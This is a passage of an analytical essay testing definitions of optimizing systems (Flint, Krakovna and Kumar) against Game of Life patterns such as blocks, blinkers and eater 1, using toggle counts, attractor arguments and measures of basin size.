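Krakovna and Kumar give a target that any pattern p meets in generation 0, namely the set of all starting configurations made by putting p into some context. Flint's comparison of sizes rules this case out, because the basin and the target are the same set, as with the bottle and its cap. But the case passes the comparison if the target is moved one generation later, so that it contains the *successors* of those starting configurations. On a finite grid with room for a stray cell that dies, some of the starting configurations share a successor, which makes the target smaller than the basin without the pattern having contributed to the difference.

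Commenters on *The ground of optimization* had a similar argument about Wentworth's program that solves for the minimum algebraically. One of them, newstorkcity, proposed counting it as an optimizing system after all. The basin would be all possible contents of the register where the program puts its answer, and the target would be the correct answer in that register. Wentworth (who comments as johnswentworth) replied that this applies to any deterministic program with an output, and asked whether every program was then an optimizer. newstorkcity answered "Pretty much, yes", but added that the optimization was not particularly interesting.

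A program that writes the number 7 into a 32-bit register and stops can start with any of 4,294,967,296 values in the register, and it always leaves a 7 there. If someone overwrites the register before the program writes to it, the change has no effect. If someone overwrites it after the program has stopped, the program doesn't restore the 7. The whole computer's configuration includes how far the program has run, so a stopped program with a wrong number in the register lies outside the basin. This limits newstorkcity's claim, since most programs don't restore their output, but running the program in a loop, as newstorkcity suggested, easily removes the limit. Another commenter pointed to a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. It recovers from any change to that variable, and does so sooner than Flint's square-root program does.

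Wentworth was unsatisfied. He thought the algebraic solver was an optimizer in a much stronger sense than a random program, and he expected a definition to specify that sense. Comparing register contents before and after a program runs can't do this, because it ignores that only the solver had a problem to solve.

In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair uses an analogy to coins to answer the more general worry that someone could invent an ordering to fit whatever happened. With a fair coin, twenty heads in a row and any particular irregular sequence of twenty flips are equally likely, about one in a million each, yet only the heads make us suspicious. Suppose that one coin in ten thousand always lands heads. After twenty heads, the odds are about 105 to 1 that we have such a coin. An irregular sequence doesn't make a rigged coin more likely. We could imagine a coin built to produce exactly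 that sequence, but we would have to divide our small initial suspicion among such coins for all 1,048,576 possible sequences.

Altair uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, to decide which outcomes to treat like twenty heads. A final state is evidence that something other than chance produced it if and only if it has a description much shorter than a list of its cells.

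Requiring the target to be simple rules out choosing an arbitrary mess of debris and calling that exact mess the goal. It helps much less with attractors, which make the basin test easy to pass and are often very simple. The empty grid has about the shortest description a grid can have, and an all-zero store is similarly simple. Extending the test from single states to sets doesn't help either, since "every configuration that lies on a cycle" is a short description whatever the rule is.

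### The empty board and its stray cells

The examples so far rely on a finite grid or a finite register. Krakovna and Kumar had the same problem on Life's infinite grid with the empty board, the example they withdrew. The target was the empty grid alone, and the basin was supposed to include grids whose live cells come in groups too small to survive. Gardner observed that a single live cell or any pair of live cells vanishes in the first generation.

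The original post gave "fewer than 3 live cells next to each other" as an example of such groups. That isn't quite safe if the groups are close together:

```
generation 0    generation 1

O.O.O           .....
.....           .OOO.
.O.O.           .....
```

No two of the five live cells on the left touch, and each would die on its own. Together, however, they give three off cells three live neighbours each, so the next generation is a blinker. The example works if every group has at most two cells and any two groups have at least two off cells between them, horizontally or vertically. Then no off cell can touch two groups, so none has three live neighbours, and the grid is empty one generation later.

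The same stray cells would make any finite pattern an optimizing system, whether it is a block, the R-pentomino or a gun that never stops growing. If a pattern p is placed in a context made up of such groups, all equally far from p, the strays are gone one generation later and the grid is in step(p), exactly as if p had been alone. So p is robust for the one-member target {step(p)} within the infinite set of such contexts.

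Krakovna and Kumar reached this result, which they call "not very interesting", after a reader asked whether the block would count too. They were right about that, but withdrawing the example did not change the formula for robustness, which still admits every finite pattern.

### Should independent parts be judged separately?

Another commenter on their post was less troubled. Imagine people going about their business on Earth while two planets twenty light-years away fall towards each other. The universe as a whole reliably reaches a state in which the planets have collided, whatever anybody on Earth does. The commenter was content to call that an optimizing system, provided that one then splits the universe into causally independent parts and analyses each of them separately. On a Life grid, an eater and a lone cell more than two cells away from it would be two systems. The lone cell's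 death would belong to its own part of the grid and not to the eater. (Independence of another kind, between the variables of a single system, appears in Ernest Nagel's and Gerd Sommerhoff's accounts of goal-directed behaviour.)

To test this proposal we need to know when two parts are independent. One way is to run them apart and together. Let a and b be two sets of live cells, and let a + b be the grid that contains both. They are independent up to generation T if

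```
stepᵗ(a + b)  =  stepᵗ(a) + stepᵗ(b)      for every t up to T
```

A block and a distant stray cell meet this condition forever. The five cells that turn into a blinker do not meet it, because each of them alone would leave nothing. A glider and a block that it will hit in generation 400 are independent until shortly before then, so whether two patterns count as independent can depend on how long we watch. The same time limit applies to the commenter's planets, which count as independent of Earth if they collide before anything from Earth could reach them.

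The proposal improves the test by excluding contexts in which the stray cells would have died without the pattern. The test then measures how the pattern fares against whatever reaches it, and will distinguish a block from a gun. This requires little more than a second and third run.

It doesn't answer the broader objection, however. The empty grid still becomes empty again after someone scatters a few live cells on it, and the commenter was willing to count it. On the three-by-three grid, every cell touches every other, so there are no distant parts to separate, but the grid still passes. Neither a random rule nor Ashby's store of digits needs irrelevant parts to have a large basin.

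### Accepting attractors as optimizers

Flint mostly accepts such cases. Ngo, using an example from Ramana Kumar, asked him whether putting a big black hole in the middle of a galaxy would make the galaxy a system that optimizes for a really big black hole. Flint said it would, and that even a large planet placed among smaller ones would qualify if all the mass eventually ended up in the large one. He compared both to the ball rolling downhill, which also qualifies and has nothing resembling agency either.

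Flint was less willing to accept examples from the commenter Chantiel, who pointed out that a leaf in the sun turns yellow from almost any initial condition and that a knife gets duller with use. He had answered an earlier version of this objection, about leaves and ageing bodies, the same way he answered it for the universe as a whole, by saying that the disordered configurations fill almost the entire basin.

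Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that if disorder disqualifies the leaf, it should also disqualify a ball that comes to rest. As the ball stops, its energy of motion turns into heat. There are vastly more ways to spread that energy among the atoms of the ball and the ground than to keep it in the ball's motion, so the resting configurations outnumber the moving ones when counted atom by atom. Flint can keep the ball only by describing the system by the ball's position and speed and leaving out the heat, but then someone else may describe the leaf by its colour and keep the leaf too.

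The Dovetail group accepts this consequence more openly. Its page *Defining optimization* says that most attempts at a definition will count any run that starts in a basin of attraction as optimizing, although people usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. The group chooses to "bite this bullet" and accept that attractors are optimizers, with agents as the more interesting class within them.

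This position is consistent, and it fits Flint's view that optimization comes in degrees. But it needs a reason to call the boring cases weak, and the relative sizes of the basin and target don't justify that label. For a random rule on N configurations, the number of configurations divided by the number on cycles is about √(2N/π). That is 204 for a 4×4 grid and about 3.4 billion for an 8×8 grid. By that comparison, a random rule is a powerful optimizer, and it gets more powerful as the grid grows. Anyone who calls attractors "weak" is therefore relying on a solution to a separate problem, which is how to measure the two sets.

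The alternative is to require more than a basin. Altair's draft on detection proposes looking inside a suspected optimizer for a stored criterion, mechanisms that sense the surroundings, and mechanisms that act on what they sense. The program that keeps setting a variable to 0 would fail this test because it never reads the variable. A random rule and Ashby's zeros would also fail. So would the ball in the valley, but Flint deliberately included it in his list of optimizing systems because he wanted a definition that did not require looking for an agent first.

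## Do still lifes and oscillators qualify as optimizers?

A block on an otherwise empty grid never changes, so whether it optimizes depends on how it responds to a disturbance. The smallest disturbance is toggling one cell. Only the 36 cells in the six-by-six square centred on the block need testing, which can be done by hand.

### Toggling every cell around a block

Each symbol in this map shows what the grid becomes after the cell at that position is toggled. The four cells in the middle are the block.

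```
=  x  H  H  x  =
x  B  x  x  B  x
H  x  =  =  x  H         =  the same block
H  x  =  =  x  H         B  a boat
x  B  x  x  B  x         H  a beehive
=  x  H  H  x  =         x  an empty grid
```

If someone switches off one of the block's cells, the other three still have two live neighbours each and survive. The missing cell has three, so it turns on again one generation later. Enthusiasts call the three-cell remnant a pre-block (LifeWiki, *Pre-block*). The repair works only for a single cell, because if two go missing at once, the remaining two have only one live neighbour each and die.

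Twelve off cells touch the block, and switching on any of them does permanent damage. Here is one of the four that touch it only at a corner, followed by one of the eight that touch it along a side:

```
corner        0      1

              O..    .O.
              .OO    O.O
              .OO    .OO

side          0      1      2      3      4

              .O.    .OO    .O.    ...    ...
              .OO    O..    O..    OO.    ...
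              .OO    .OO    .O.    ...    ...
```

The live cell added at the corner gives the nearest block cell a fourth live neighbour. The added cell and that block cell both die, two off cells beside them turn on, and the result is a boat. The live cell added at the side gives two block cells a fourth live neighbour. Those two die, and the remaining pattern dies out within four generations of the change.

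The outer ring has twenty cells. A live cell there doesn't touch the block and dies at once, but before it dies it can be the third live neighbour of an off cell in the gap.

```
middle of a side     0       1       2

                     .O..    ....    ....
                     ....    .OO.    .OO.
                     .OO.    .OO.    O..O
                     .OO.    .OO.    .OO.

next to a corner     0      1

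                     O..    ...
                     ...    .O.
                     .OO    .OO
                     .OO    .OO
```

In the upper run, two cells turn on, forming a solid rectangle that then becomes a beehive. In the lower run, only one cell turns on. This leaves a block with an extra cell along its side, the pattern that vanishes in four generations, so the whole collapse takes five. When the stray cell is at one of the four corners of the outer ring, the only off cell that touches both it and the block has just two live neighbours, so nothing turns on and the block stays as it was.

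Vidunas and Vaicekauskas report the same totals for a block on a six-by-six grid with joined edges: 8 toggles lead to a block, 16 to an empty grid, 8 to a beehive and 4 to a boat.

### One set of runs, three verdicts

To turn these outcomes into a verdict, someone has to choose a target.

| Target | Successes among all 36 toggles | Successes among the 20 outer toggles |
|---|---|---|
| This block, alone on the grid | 8 | 4 |
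| Any still life except the empty grid | 20 | 12 |
| Any unchanging configuration, including the empty grid | 36 | 20 |

So the block either usually fails, succeeds slightly more often than not, or never fails. Sixteen of the 36 results depend on whether the empty grid counts as a still life, and usage varies. LifeWiki's *Still life* says only that people sometimes assume still lifes are non-empty.

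A block, a boat and a beehive have little in common except that they don't change, and we would not normally say that a block has recovered when it becomes a beehive. The block therefore differs from Flint's tree, which one could cite to defend the middle row. The tree also grows into a different member of its target set after someone saws off a branch, but the members of that set are all full-grown trees.

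Not all still lifes get the perfect score in the last row. The tub, for example, consists of four live cells around an off one, like a boat without its corner cell. Switching on the tub's centre cell eventually produces four blinkers, which never stop changing.

The right-hand column covers the toggles that Krakovna and Kumar's default mask allows. Since the mask takes up the sixteen central cells, a context with one live cell can test only the outer ring. That leaves out the four removals, which are the only damage to itself that the block can repair. Shrinking the mask to the block's own cells only lowers the score, to 4 out of 32, because it adds the twelve harmful positions that touch the block.

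Their definition requires success in every context of C, so 4 out of 20 is a failure. Keeping only the four corner contexts would turn it into a success. Alternatively, we can keep all twenty and look for the minimal property, the smallest target that every run reaches. The four corner contexts all lead to the lone block. The eight beehive contexts lead to beehives in four different positions, and the other eight lead to the empty grid. No run in one of these groups passes through a state that belongs to another, so the minimal property has six members, one for each of these end states. It is hard to take this set seriously as a behavioural objective.

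### The same test in biology

Biologists apply the single-toggle test to Boolean networks, which model how genes switch one another on and off. The usual measure is *coherence*. *Upper bound for the stability of Boolean networks* (2025) credits the measure to Willadsen, Triesch and Wiles, and defines a state's coherence as the share of single-bit changes after which the network still reaches the same attractor. The coherence of a basin or a whole network is the average over its states.

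Life on a six-by-six grid with joined edges is a Boolean network with 36 nodes, and a single block on that grid has a coherence of 8/36, or about 0.22. On the three-by-three grid, each of the 126 four-cell still lifes has a coherence of 0 because toggling any cell leads to the empty grid. The empty grid has a coherence of 1.

States within one basin can score quite differently. The empty grid's basin averages only about 0.67 because it includes configurations with three or five live cells, and many toggles turn those into a four-cell still life. An attractor can also be less stable than its basin. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2025) studies networks in which a single input can often fix a gene's next state regardless of the other inputs. These networks are more coherent overall than random ones, but their attractors are less stable relative to the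 basins around them because the attractors cluster near the boundaries.

Flint's definition concerns changes made while a system is still moving toward its target, but the 36 toggles all change a block that is already there. The score on those toggles therefore doesn't determine how well the system would score on changes made along the way.

### How much is a block like a bottle cap?

Krakovna and Kumar liken the block to a bottle cap. They told a reader of *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* that the block would count as an optimizing system if it could survive collisions, for example with a glider, but they expected most random perturbations that overlap with it to destroy it.

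If "overlap" includes the margin, single toggles support them fairly well. Of the sixteen possible toggles on the block and its margin, eight destroy the block and four turn it into a boat. The block recovers from the other four, which each remove one of its own cells. The bottle failed Flint's test because its basin is no larger than its target, since a damaged cap doesn't regrow lost plastic. A block passes this part of the test because its basin also includes damaged blocks.

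Few still lifes can repair the loss of any one of their cells. To do so in one generation, every live cell must have exactly three live neighbours, because a dead cell turns on only if it has three. According to LifeWiki's *Block*, the block is the only finite *strict* still life that meets this condition (a strict still life is, roughly, one that doesn't split into parts that would be stable on their own). The tub and the beehive both die out if they lose any single cell. Yet the tub looks sturdier than the block when Vidunas and Vaicekauskas count harmful toggles, with 25 for the tub and 28 for the block.

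Builders of larger patterns rely on the block's ability to repair itself. In some oscillators, a moving cluster hits a block and leaves a pre-block or another remnant, from which the block grows back. LifeWiki classes the block as an eater because it can absorb certain boats, loaves and beehives, although a single glider can destroy it in several ways. The block and the eater therefore differ mainly in what they can absorb, though the table of analogies has "No" for the block and "Yes" for the eater.

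A block can also reappear without having repaired itself. Enthusiasts call a block "transparent" when a reaction destroys it and later leaves a new block in the same place. This coincidence is more likely because blocks are so common. LifeWiki estimates that the chance of finding one at any given position after a random grid settles is about 1 in 473. A test that checks only the final state doesn't distinguish such a coincidence from a recovery.

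A still life with 306 live cells, described by Salo and Törmä, is a closer match to the bottle cap. It contains a patch of 584 cells, some live and some off, that can be present in one generation only if it was present in the generation before. Toggling any cell of the patch therefore means that the patch can never reappear there, so the still life never returns either. A block, by contrast, recovers from the removal of any one of its four cells. A suitable glider can also destroy the still life.

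Krakovna and Kumar's "No" therefore seems right for disturbances that come from the surroundings, which are the ones their formalism tests. For the loss of a single cell, however, the block is a small optimizing system by Flint's definition. Its target is one configuration, the intact block, and its basin includes the versions with one cell missing.

### Do oscillators do any better?

Krakovna and Kumar show that an oscillator is robust for any chosen phase of its cycle. This gives little reason to count oscillators as optimizers, because the only context they use is the empty grid, where nothing disturbs the oscillator. With a single context, every pattern is robust for every state it passes through, whether or not it repeats. The R-pentomino, for example, is robust within the empty grid for whatever pattern it has become after 500 generations.

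The blinker gives a better idea of how an oscillator copes with disturbance. There are 35 toggles within two cells of its live cells:

```
=  H  x  F  x  H  =
=  x  H  F  H  x  =      =  the same blinker
=  H  x  x  x  H  =      H  a beehive
=  x  H  F  H  x  =      F  four blinkers
=  H  x  F  x  H  =      x  an empty grid
```

The blinker never repairs any damage. Removing any one of its three live cells, which are in the middle of the central row, leaves two live cells, and these always die. All ten harmless toggles are in the outermost columns, where the stray cell dies without affecting the blinker.

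The blinker nevertheless scores higher than the block, with 10 successes out of 35 against 8 out of 36. These fractions depend on how much empty space the test includes. Under the default mask, which covers the fifteen central cells, the gap widens to 10 out of 20 against 4 out of 20. Most of the blinker's advantage comes from counting a stray cell that dies by itself as equally good evidence of robustness as damage that the pattern repairs.

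A target of all unchanging configurations makes even less sense for the blinker than it did for the block. It gives 21 successes out of 35, and the blinker is gone in all 21.

### Why the target needs every phase

The blinker's scores assume a target that contains both the horizontal and the vertical bar, since a blinker can achieve a target with only one of them but never fix it. Likewise, any oscillator leaves the target in every cycle if the target lacks even one of its phases.

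The target therefore grows with the period. A block's target needs one configuration and a blinker's needs two. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas found a pattern of period 220 on a ten-by-ten grid with joined edges, and its target would need 220 configurations. By Flint's comparison of sizes, this target is much larger than the block's, although both patterns only repeat themselves.

Including every phase in the target also means ignoring timing. Toggling four cells changes a blinker from the horizontal bar to the vertical one. The new configuration is in the target and the blinker keeps oscillating, but it stays one generation out of step with the undisturbed run forever, which would count as damage if the blinker were being used as a clock.

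### Cycles that attract and cycles that only repeat

An oscillator repeats itself, and so does the orbiting satellite that Flint calls a limit cycle but not an optimizing system. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Limit cycle* defines a limit cycle as an *isolated* closed trajectory, meaning that no other closed trajectories lie arbitrarily close to it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Limit Cycles* explains that nearby trajectories may spiral towards a closed loop, spiral away from it, or be closed loops themselves, and that in the last case the loop is not a limit cycle.

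These two systems show the difference. Here r is a point's distance from the centre, θ is its angle, and a prime denotes a rate of change:

```
attracting cycle      r' = r(1 − r)      θ' = 1
neutral cycle         r' = 0             θ' = 1
```

In both systems, a point at r = 1 circles forever. If the point is moved out to r = 2, r falls back towards 1 in the attracting system, and after one full turn the point is within a tenth of a percent of its original circle. In the neutral system, the point keeps circling at r = 2.

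An ideal satellite, with no air to slow it, belongs with the neutral system because its orbit is one of a family of closed orbits. The University of Waterloo's *Limit cycles and separatrix cycles* describes such families in Hamiltonian systems, which include frictionless motion under gravity. A pendulum clock would have been a better example of a limit cycle, since its mechanism returns the swing to its usual width after a small push. But nearby trajectories can also spiral away from a limit cycle, so only a stable one, which they spiral toward from both sides, has the basin Flint wants.

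Neither system corrects the angle. If someone pushes the point a quarter of the way round the circle, it stays a quarter-turn ahead, just as the blinker stays out of step.

Life has no arbitrarily small nudges, but the distinction carries over. Take a world with two cells, x and y, in which x switches between 0 and 1 every generation:

```
             rule for y        cycles of xy

system A     y becomes 0       00 → 10 → 00
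system B     y stays put       00 → 10 → 00   and   01 → 11 → 01
```

Starting from 00, both systems repeat the cycle 00 → 10 → 00 forever, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. If someone toggles y, system A returns to that cycle one generation later, while system B moves to its other cycle and stays there. If the target is the first cycle, only system A has a basin larger than the target.

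The word "attractor" can obscure this difference. Flint describes an optimizing system as a dynamical system with one or more attractors. Researchers who study finite networks use "attractor" for every periodic orbit that a trajectory can end in, as *Correcting hidden sampling biases in null models of canalizing Boolean networks* (2026) does. By that usage, both of system B's cycles are attractors, although no state outside either cycle leads into it. Every finite deterministic system would then fit Flint's description of an optimizing system, including the reversible ones.

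Life has oscillators of both kinds. Salo and Törmä found an infinite one, which they call the marching band, that repeats a tile of eight cells by four and has period 2. No configuration other than its own two phases ever leads to it, so it fails Flint's test in the same way as the bottle. Other configurations do turn into a blinker, such as the five scattered cells described earlier, but a blinker with one cell missing never becomes a blinker again.

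## Do eaters qualify as optimizers?

In Krakovna and Kumar's table of analogies, the eater is the only existing pattern marked "Yes". Stephen Silver's *Life Lexicon* defines an eater as any still life that can interact with certain patterns without permanent damage. The standard example is eater 1. According to LifeWiki, several enthusiasts noticed it independently in 1971, and Bill Gosper discovered late that year that it can absorb a glider.

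### How eater 1 absorbs a glider

Here the glider comes in from the top left. E marks a live cell in one of the eater's seven positions, and O marks any other live cell.

```
0          1          2          3

.O......   ........   ........   ........
..O.....   O.O.....   ..O.....   .O......
OOO.....   .OO.....   O.O.....   ..OO....
........   .O......   .OO.....   .OOO....
....EE..   ....EE..   ....EE..   ...OEE..
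....E.E.   ....E.E.   ....E.E.   ....E.E.
......E.   ......E.   ......E.   ......E.
......EE   ......EE   ......EE   ......EE

4          5          6

........   ........   ........
..O.....   ........   ........
...O....   ..O.....   ........
.O......   ........   ........
.....E..   ....EE..   ....EE..
...OE.E.   ....E.E.   ....E.E.
......E.   ......E.   ......E.
......EE   ......EE   ......EE
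```

The glider flies normally up to generation 2. In generation 3, two extra cells turn on next to the eater's top left corner. The corner cell now has four live neighbours, so it dies. In generation 4, a new live cell diagonally below the empty corner gives it a third live neighbour, and the corner turns on again in generation 5. The one stray cell left over from the glider dies, and the eater is alone from generation 6 onwards.

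LifeWiki lists eater 1 as the smallest glider eater and the fastest to recover. It gives the recovery time as four generations, which matches the count from generation 2 to generation 6. Only one of eater 1's seven cells ever turns off, and only for one generation. A much larger eater in the *Life Lexicon* takes 25 generations to recover.

The eater needs the glider to make this repair. If the same corner cell is switched off with nothing else nearby, the empty corner has only two live neighbours, so it stays off, and the rest of the eater dies out within six generations. The eater survives the glider because the collision that removes the corner also leaves a live cell in the right place to restore it. A block, by contrast, restores any single missing cell by itself.

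### Which arrivals does it survive?

Gliders travelling down and to the right can follow any of infinitely many parallel diagonals, which enthusiasts call lanes. Moving the glider by one column puts it on a neighbouring lane, with very different results (E and O have the same meaning as above):

```
one column to the right

0          2          4          5

..O.....   ........   ........   ........
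...O....   ...O....   ........   ........
.OOO....   .O......   ........   ........
........   ..O..O..   ........   ........
....EE..   ........   ........   ........
....E.E.   ....E.E.   .....OE.   .....O.O
......E.   ......E.   .....OEO   ........
......EE   ......EE   ......EE   .....O.E

one column to the left

4          7          8          16

........   ........   ........   ........
.O......   ........   ........   ....O...
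..O.....   ........   ........   ...OOO..
OOO.....   .OO.....   ........   ..OO.OO.
....EE..   ....EE..   ...OEE..   ........
....E.E.   ....E.E.   ....E.E.   ........
......E.   ......E.   ......E.   ......E.
......EE   ......EE   ......EE   ......E.
........   ........   ........   ......O.
```

With the glider one column to the right, the two patterns destroy each other, leaving four isolated cells in generation 5 and an empty grid in generation 6. With the glider one column to the left, the eater is whole again in generation 7, but two live cells remain beside it. Both die in the next generation, but they also cause a cell next to the corner to turn on. This extra cell destroys the eater, and by generation 16 the grid contains a blinker and an eight-cell cluster that is still changing.

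Eater 1 can also deflect a glider by a right angle, but only once, and builders use it as a "one-time turner", according to the *Life Lexicon*. Gliders on most lanes miss the eater and fly on forever, so the grid never contains the eater alone.

Altair wondered whether the glider's phase matters as well as its lane. It doesn't matter against a still life such as the eater. Because of the glider's four-generation cycle, any two gliders moving the same way along a lane are the same glider at different times. The eater stays the same until the collision, so phase affects only the time of the collision. Phase can matter for a lightweight spaceship, which moves two cells every four generations, so two of them on the same track can be permanently one cell out of step.

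Krakovna and Kumar replaced "spaceships" with "gliders" after Altair's comment, but the new wording still included gliders on the wrong lanes and left out some spaceships that eater 1 can absorb. The *Life Lexicon* shows the eater absorbing a lightweight and a middleweight spaceship, but says it cannot absorb a heavyweight one.

A second glider on the same lane cannot reach eater 1 before it has recovered from the first. The eater needs only four generations to recover. Gliders less than 14 generations apart interfere with each other, as Wolfram notes when describing the fastest possible glider gun, so they would not arrive as two gliders. Eater 1 can therefore absorb even the densest possible stream on its lane.

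The starting distance matters too. In the ConwayLife forum thread *Spaceship Eaters*, Tawal and WhiteHawk (2025) discussed a possible new eater made of two tubs, with a glider drawn right next to one of them. WhiteHawk rejected it because the glider was "not rewindable to infinity". If the glider had flown in from a distance, its cells one generation earlier and those of the nearer tub would together have turned on a cell that is off in Tawal's drawing. Krakovna and Kumar's contexts do allow a glider to start just outside the mask, in a position it could not have reached by flying.

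### The case for a yes

If the contexts are limited to those with finitely many gliders, all on the right lane and far enough away, the target contains only the grid with the eater alone on it. Any grid with a glider still approaching is outside the target but evolves into it, so the basin is larger than the target, which is not true of the bottle cap.

The eater also changes the outcome. Without it, the glider in the same context flies on forever. The empty board, which Krakovna and Kumar withdrew as an example, makes no such difference, because the stray cells around it die on their own.

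The same control separates these contexts from those Altair added to the basin, in which everything but the eater dies out on its own. Only the contexts in which the eater absorbs something support the "Yes".

However, the starting configurations in those contexts are less varied than they look. An eater with one glider a thousand cells away eventually becomes an eater with the same glider ten cells away, so all the starts with one glider on the right lane are points on a single trajectory. Starting with several gliders gives more variety. With two, each gap of at least 14 generations gives a separate trajectory, and all these trajectories merge once the eater has absorbed the first glider. The bottle cap, which *Defining optimization* describes as a small change that keeps the water in the small interior of the bottle, differs from the eater in this respect too, because it limits where the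 water can go without bringing different arrangements of it together.

The restriction to finitely many gliders is necessary because Krakovna and Kumar require only the agent to be a finite pattern, so a context may contain an endless stream of gliders. If the stream arrived on a suitable lane, eater 1 would absorb every glider without lasting damage. But more gliders would always be coming, so the eater would never be alone on the grid, which would be a failure under the definition.

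An eater can also fail because of another eater. LifeWiki's *Two eaters* describes how two eater 1s, placed close together in the right way, form an oscillator of period 3. Neither eater destroys the other or settles into a fixed shape.

### Covering more lanes

Dave Buckingham found a larger eater in the 1970s, now called eater 2:

```
OO.O...
OO.OOO.
......O
OO.OOO.
.O.O...
.O.O...
..O....
```

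Eater 2 recovers more slowly than eater 1, and the *Life Lexicon* explains that this lets it absorb a glider in a position that would destroy eater 1. Because eater 2 is also symmetrical about a diagonal, it can handle gliders on four adjacent lanes. Oscar Cunningham counts four too in his comment on *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, and adds that patterns in Life are generally not robust.

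Ordinary eaters placed side by side don't reliably cover a wider front, because parts of each eater get in the way of neighbouring lanes and a glider headed for one eater can hit another in the wrong place. Cunningham suggests using *highway robbers* instead. According to LifeWiki's *Highway robber*, these remove a glider from one lane, let gliders on the next lane pass, and then return to their original state. Several of them, each set back from the last, would form a wall that stops gliders from one direction on many adjacent lanes.

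Cunningham notes that such a wall would be very oblique and would fail if two gliders came in on the same lane too close together. The highway robber shown on LifeWiki needs 742 generations between gliders. A glider that follows the first by at least 47 generations, but arrives before the mechanism is ready, passes it on the same lane. The wall would therefore let through most of a dense stream that a single eater 1 could absorb completely.

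A highway robber also sends out a signal, usually another glider, for every glider it removes. Unless the builder adds eaters to absorb these signals, the wall never ends up alone on the grid, so it would miss the target that Krakovna and Kumar set for the eater. According to LifeWiki, it is an open problem whether a still life could absorb gliders at its edge, leave the next lane clear and recover in under 100 generations.

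Eater 1 handles gliders in one lane at any possible rate of arrival, while the wall handles many lanes at a low rate. Which is more robust depends on the gliders one expects, so Flint was right to doubt that one number could capture robustness. Neither design can handle gliders from every direction, which would take a far more elaborate pattern.

### The glider, the eater or the whole grid?

Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to Flint's ball in a valley. In *The ground of optimization*, that system includes both the ball and the valley, and the ball is the part that moves. On the Life grid the glider moves, so it corresponds to the ball and the eater corresponds to the valley, which makes the analogy weaker than it first appears.

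The slope still brings the ball to the bottom if someone pushes it sideways, but a glider moved sideways by a single cell destroys the eater. Moving the glider back along its lane is harmless because it only delays the collision. The eater doesn't affect the glider until they are almost touching, and the glider arrives only because it was already in the right lane. In large constructions, a person has usually put it there. Wolfram found that the eater is the most common component of recorded Life patterns, although it appears quite rarely when a random grid settles.

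Damaging the glider while it is still far from the eater gives mixed results. If the glider has the shape shown in generation 0, switching off the middle or right-hand cell of its bottom row makes it die out, leaving only the eater. Switching off any of its other three cells leaves a beehive, a block or four blinkers as well as the eater. The eater plays no part in any of these outcomes, including the two in which it ends up alone.

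On Flint's view, the whole grid is the optimizing system, and neither the glider nor the eater optimizes the other. The rule that moves the glider contributes as much as the eater does.

This also means that Flint's definition cannot classify an eater on its own. A grid containing an eater and a glider tends towards the target if the glider is on the right lane, but not if it is one lane over. Krakovna and Kumar can classify the eater itself because they hold one pattern fixed and vary its surroundings, though their answer depends on which surroundings they allow.

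Whether an eater qualifies also depends on the target, which requires the eater to be intact and every other cell to be off. If the eater didn't have to be intact, the collision that destroys it and empties the grid would count as a success. Every glider that misses would count too if an intact eater were the only requirement, and the eater would meet the target in generation 0, before anything had happened to it.

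Krakovna and Kumar are therefore right to answer "Yes", but only for a narrow claim. An eater 1 with finitely many gliders approaching on one lane forms an optimizing system, and the eater makes the gliders disappear. Flint counts a ball rolling in a valley as a weak case of optimization, and this case is weaker because the valley corrects sideways pushes and the eater does not. The broader claim that eaters withstand disturbance is false, because switching off the corner cell of an eater 1 destroys it, as does switching on the cell to the left of that corner.

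## How can the size of a basin and of a target be measured?

Flint's definition and Krakovna and Kumar's version both depend on the sizes of a basin and a target, but neither includes a way to measure them. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* lists some candidate measures: the number of configurations in a set, the number of live cells in them, the smallest rectangle around those cells, and the length of a description. The block and eater 1 are convenient test cases because Krakovna and Kumar call only one of them an optimizing system.

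### Counting configurations

Counting contexts gives eater 1 no better a score than a block. Each has a target with one member, the pattern alone on the grid, and infinitely many contexts that lead to it. A glider can start at any distance along the correct lane and eater 1 will still end up alone. A block also ends up alone if a single stray cell starts at any of infinitely many distant positions, because the cell dies in the next generation.

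Cardinality can't show whether the block or the eater has the larger basin, because on an infinite grid both basins have as many configurations as the whole space. Given infinitely many cells, all far from the pattern and from each other, we can switch on any selection of them without changing the outcome, because isolated live cells die in the next step. There are as many such selections as real numbers, and the grid has the same number of configurations.

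*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* raises the same problem for ordinary numbers. A square-root program can start from any positive number and end in a small interval around the root. The interval contains as many numbers as the basin, even though the program has clearly narrowed the range. For numbers, we could compare lengths instead, but the Life grid has no equally obvious alternative to counting.

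### The choice of window

We could count only the single-cell toggles inside a finite square. On the whole grid, 28 such toggles harm a lone block, so in an n by n square centred on the block (with n at least 6), the share of toggles that are harmless is 1 − 28/n².

| n | Share of toggles that the block survives |
|---|---|
| 6 | 22% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.997% |

The share of gliders that an eater absorbs falls towards zero as the square grows, whereas its share of harmless toggles approaches 100%. Suppose a single glider, always in the same phase and flying down and to the right, can start at any of the n² positions in a square centred on an eater. About n/2 of those positions are upstream of the eater on any given lane, so each lane accounts for about 1/(2n) of the starts. At n = 100, that is 0.5% for the one lane that eater 1 covers and about 2% for the four that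 eater 2 covers.

Another option is to fill the surroundings at random, turning on each cell outside the mask with probability q. The size of the basin is then the probability that the pattern reaches its target. In a finite window with q = 1/2, this equals the fraction of contexts in which the pattern reaches its target.

On the infinite grid, the basin size is zero for a block, an eater or any other finite pattern that has to end up alone. For any generation t, an endless random fill almost certainly contains, somewhere far away, a block with nothing else within t cells of it. Influence travels at most one cell per generation, so that block is still there in generation t and the pattern is not alone.

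A finite window avoids the zero, but the result then depends on the window's size and the density q. With 1% of cells on, the sixteen cells of the outer ring that could harm a block have an 85% chance of all being off, so the block would look fairly sturdy in a small window. A window of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, however, should contain about four places where three live cells form a block with a corner missing. Each becomes a new block if nothing interferes, so the original is unlikely to end up alone.

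### Basin stability

Power grids and the climate pose a similar problem, because such systems often have several attractors and can suffer large disturbances. Menck and colleagues introduced *basin stability* in 2013 to deal with it. As *Ambient Forcing* (2022) explains, they used the volume of a basin to indicate how likely the system is to return to its operating state. In practice, researchers draw many starting points at random and count how many lead to the attractor. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping* (2020) does this for interacting parts of the climate system.

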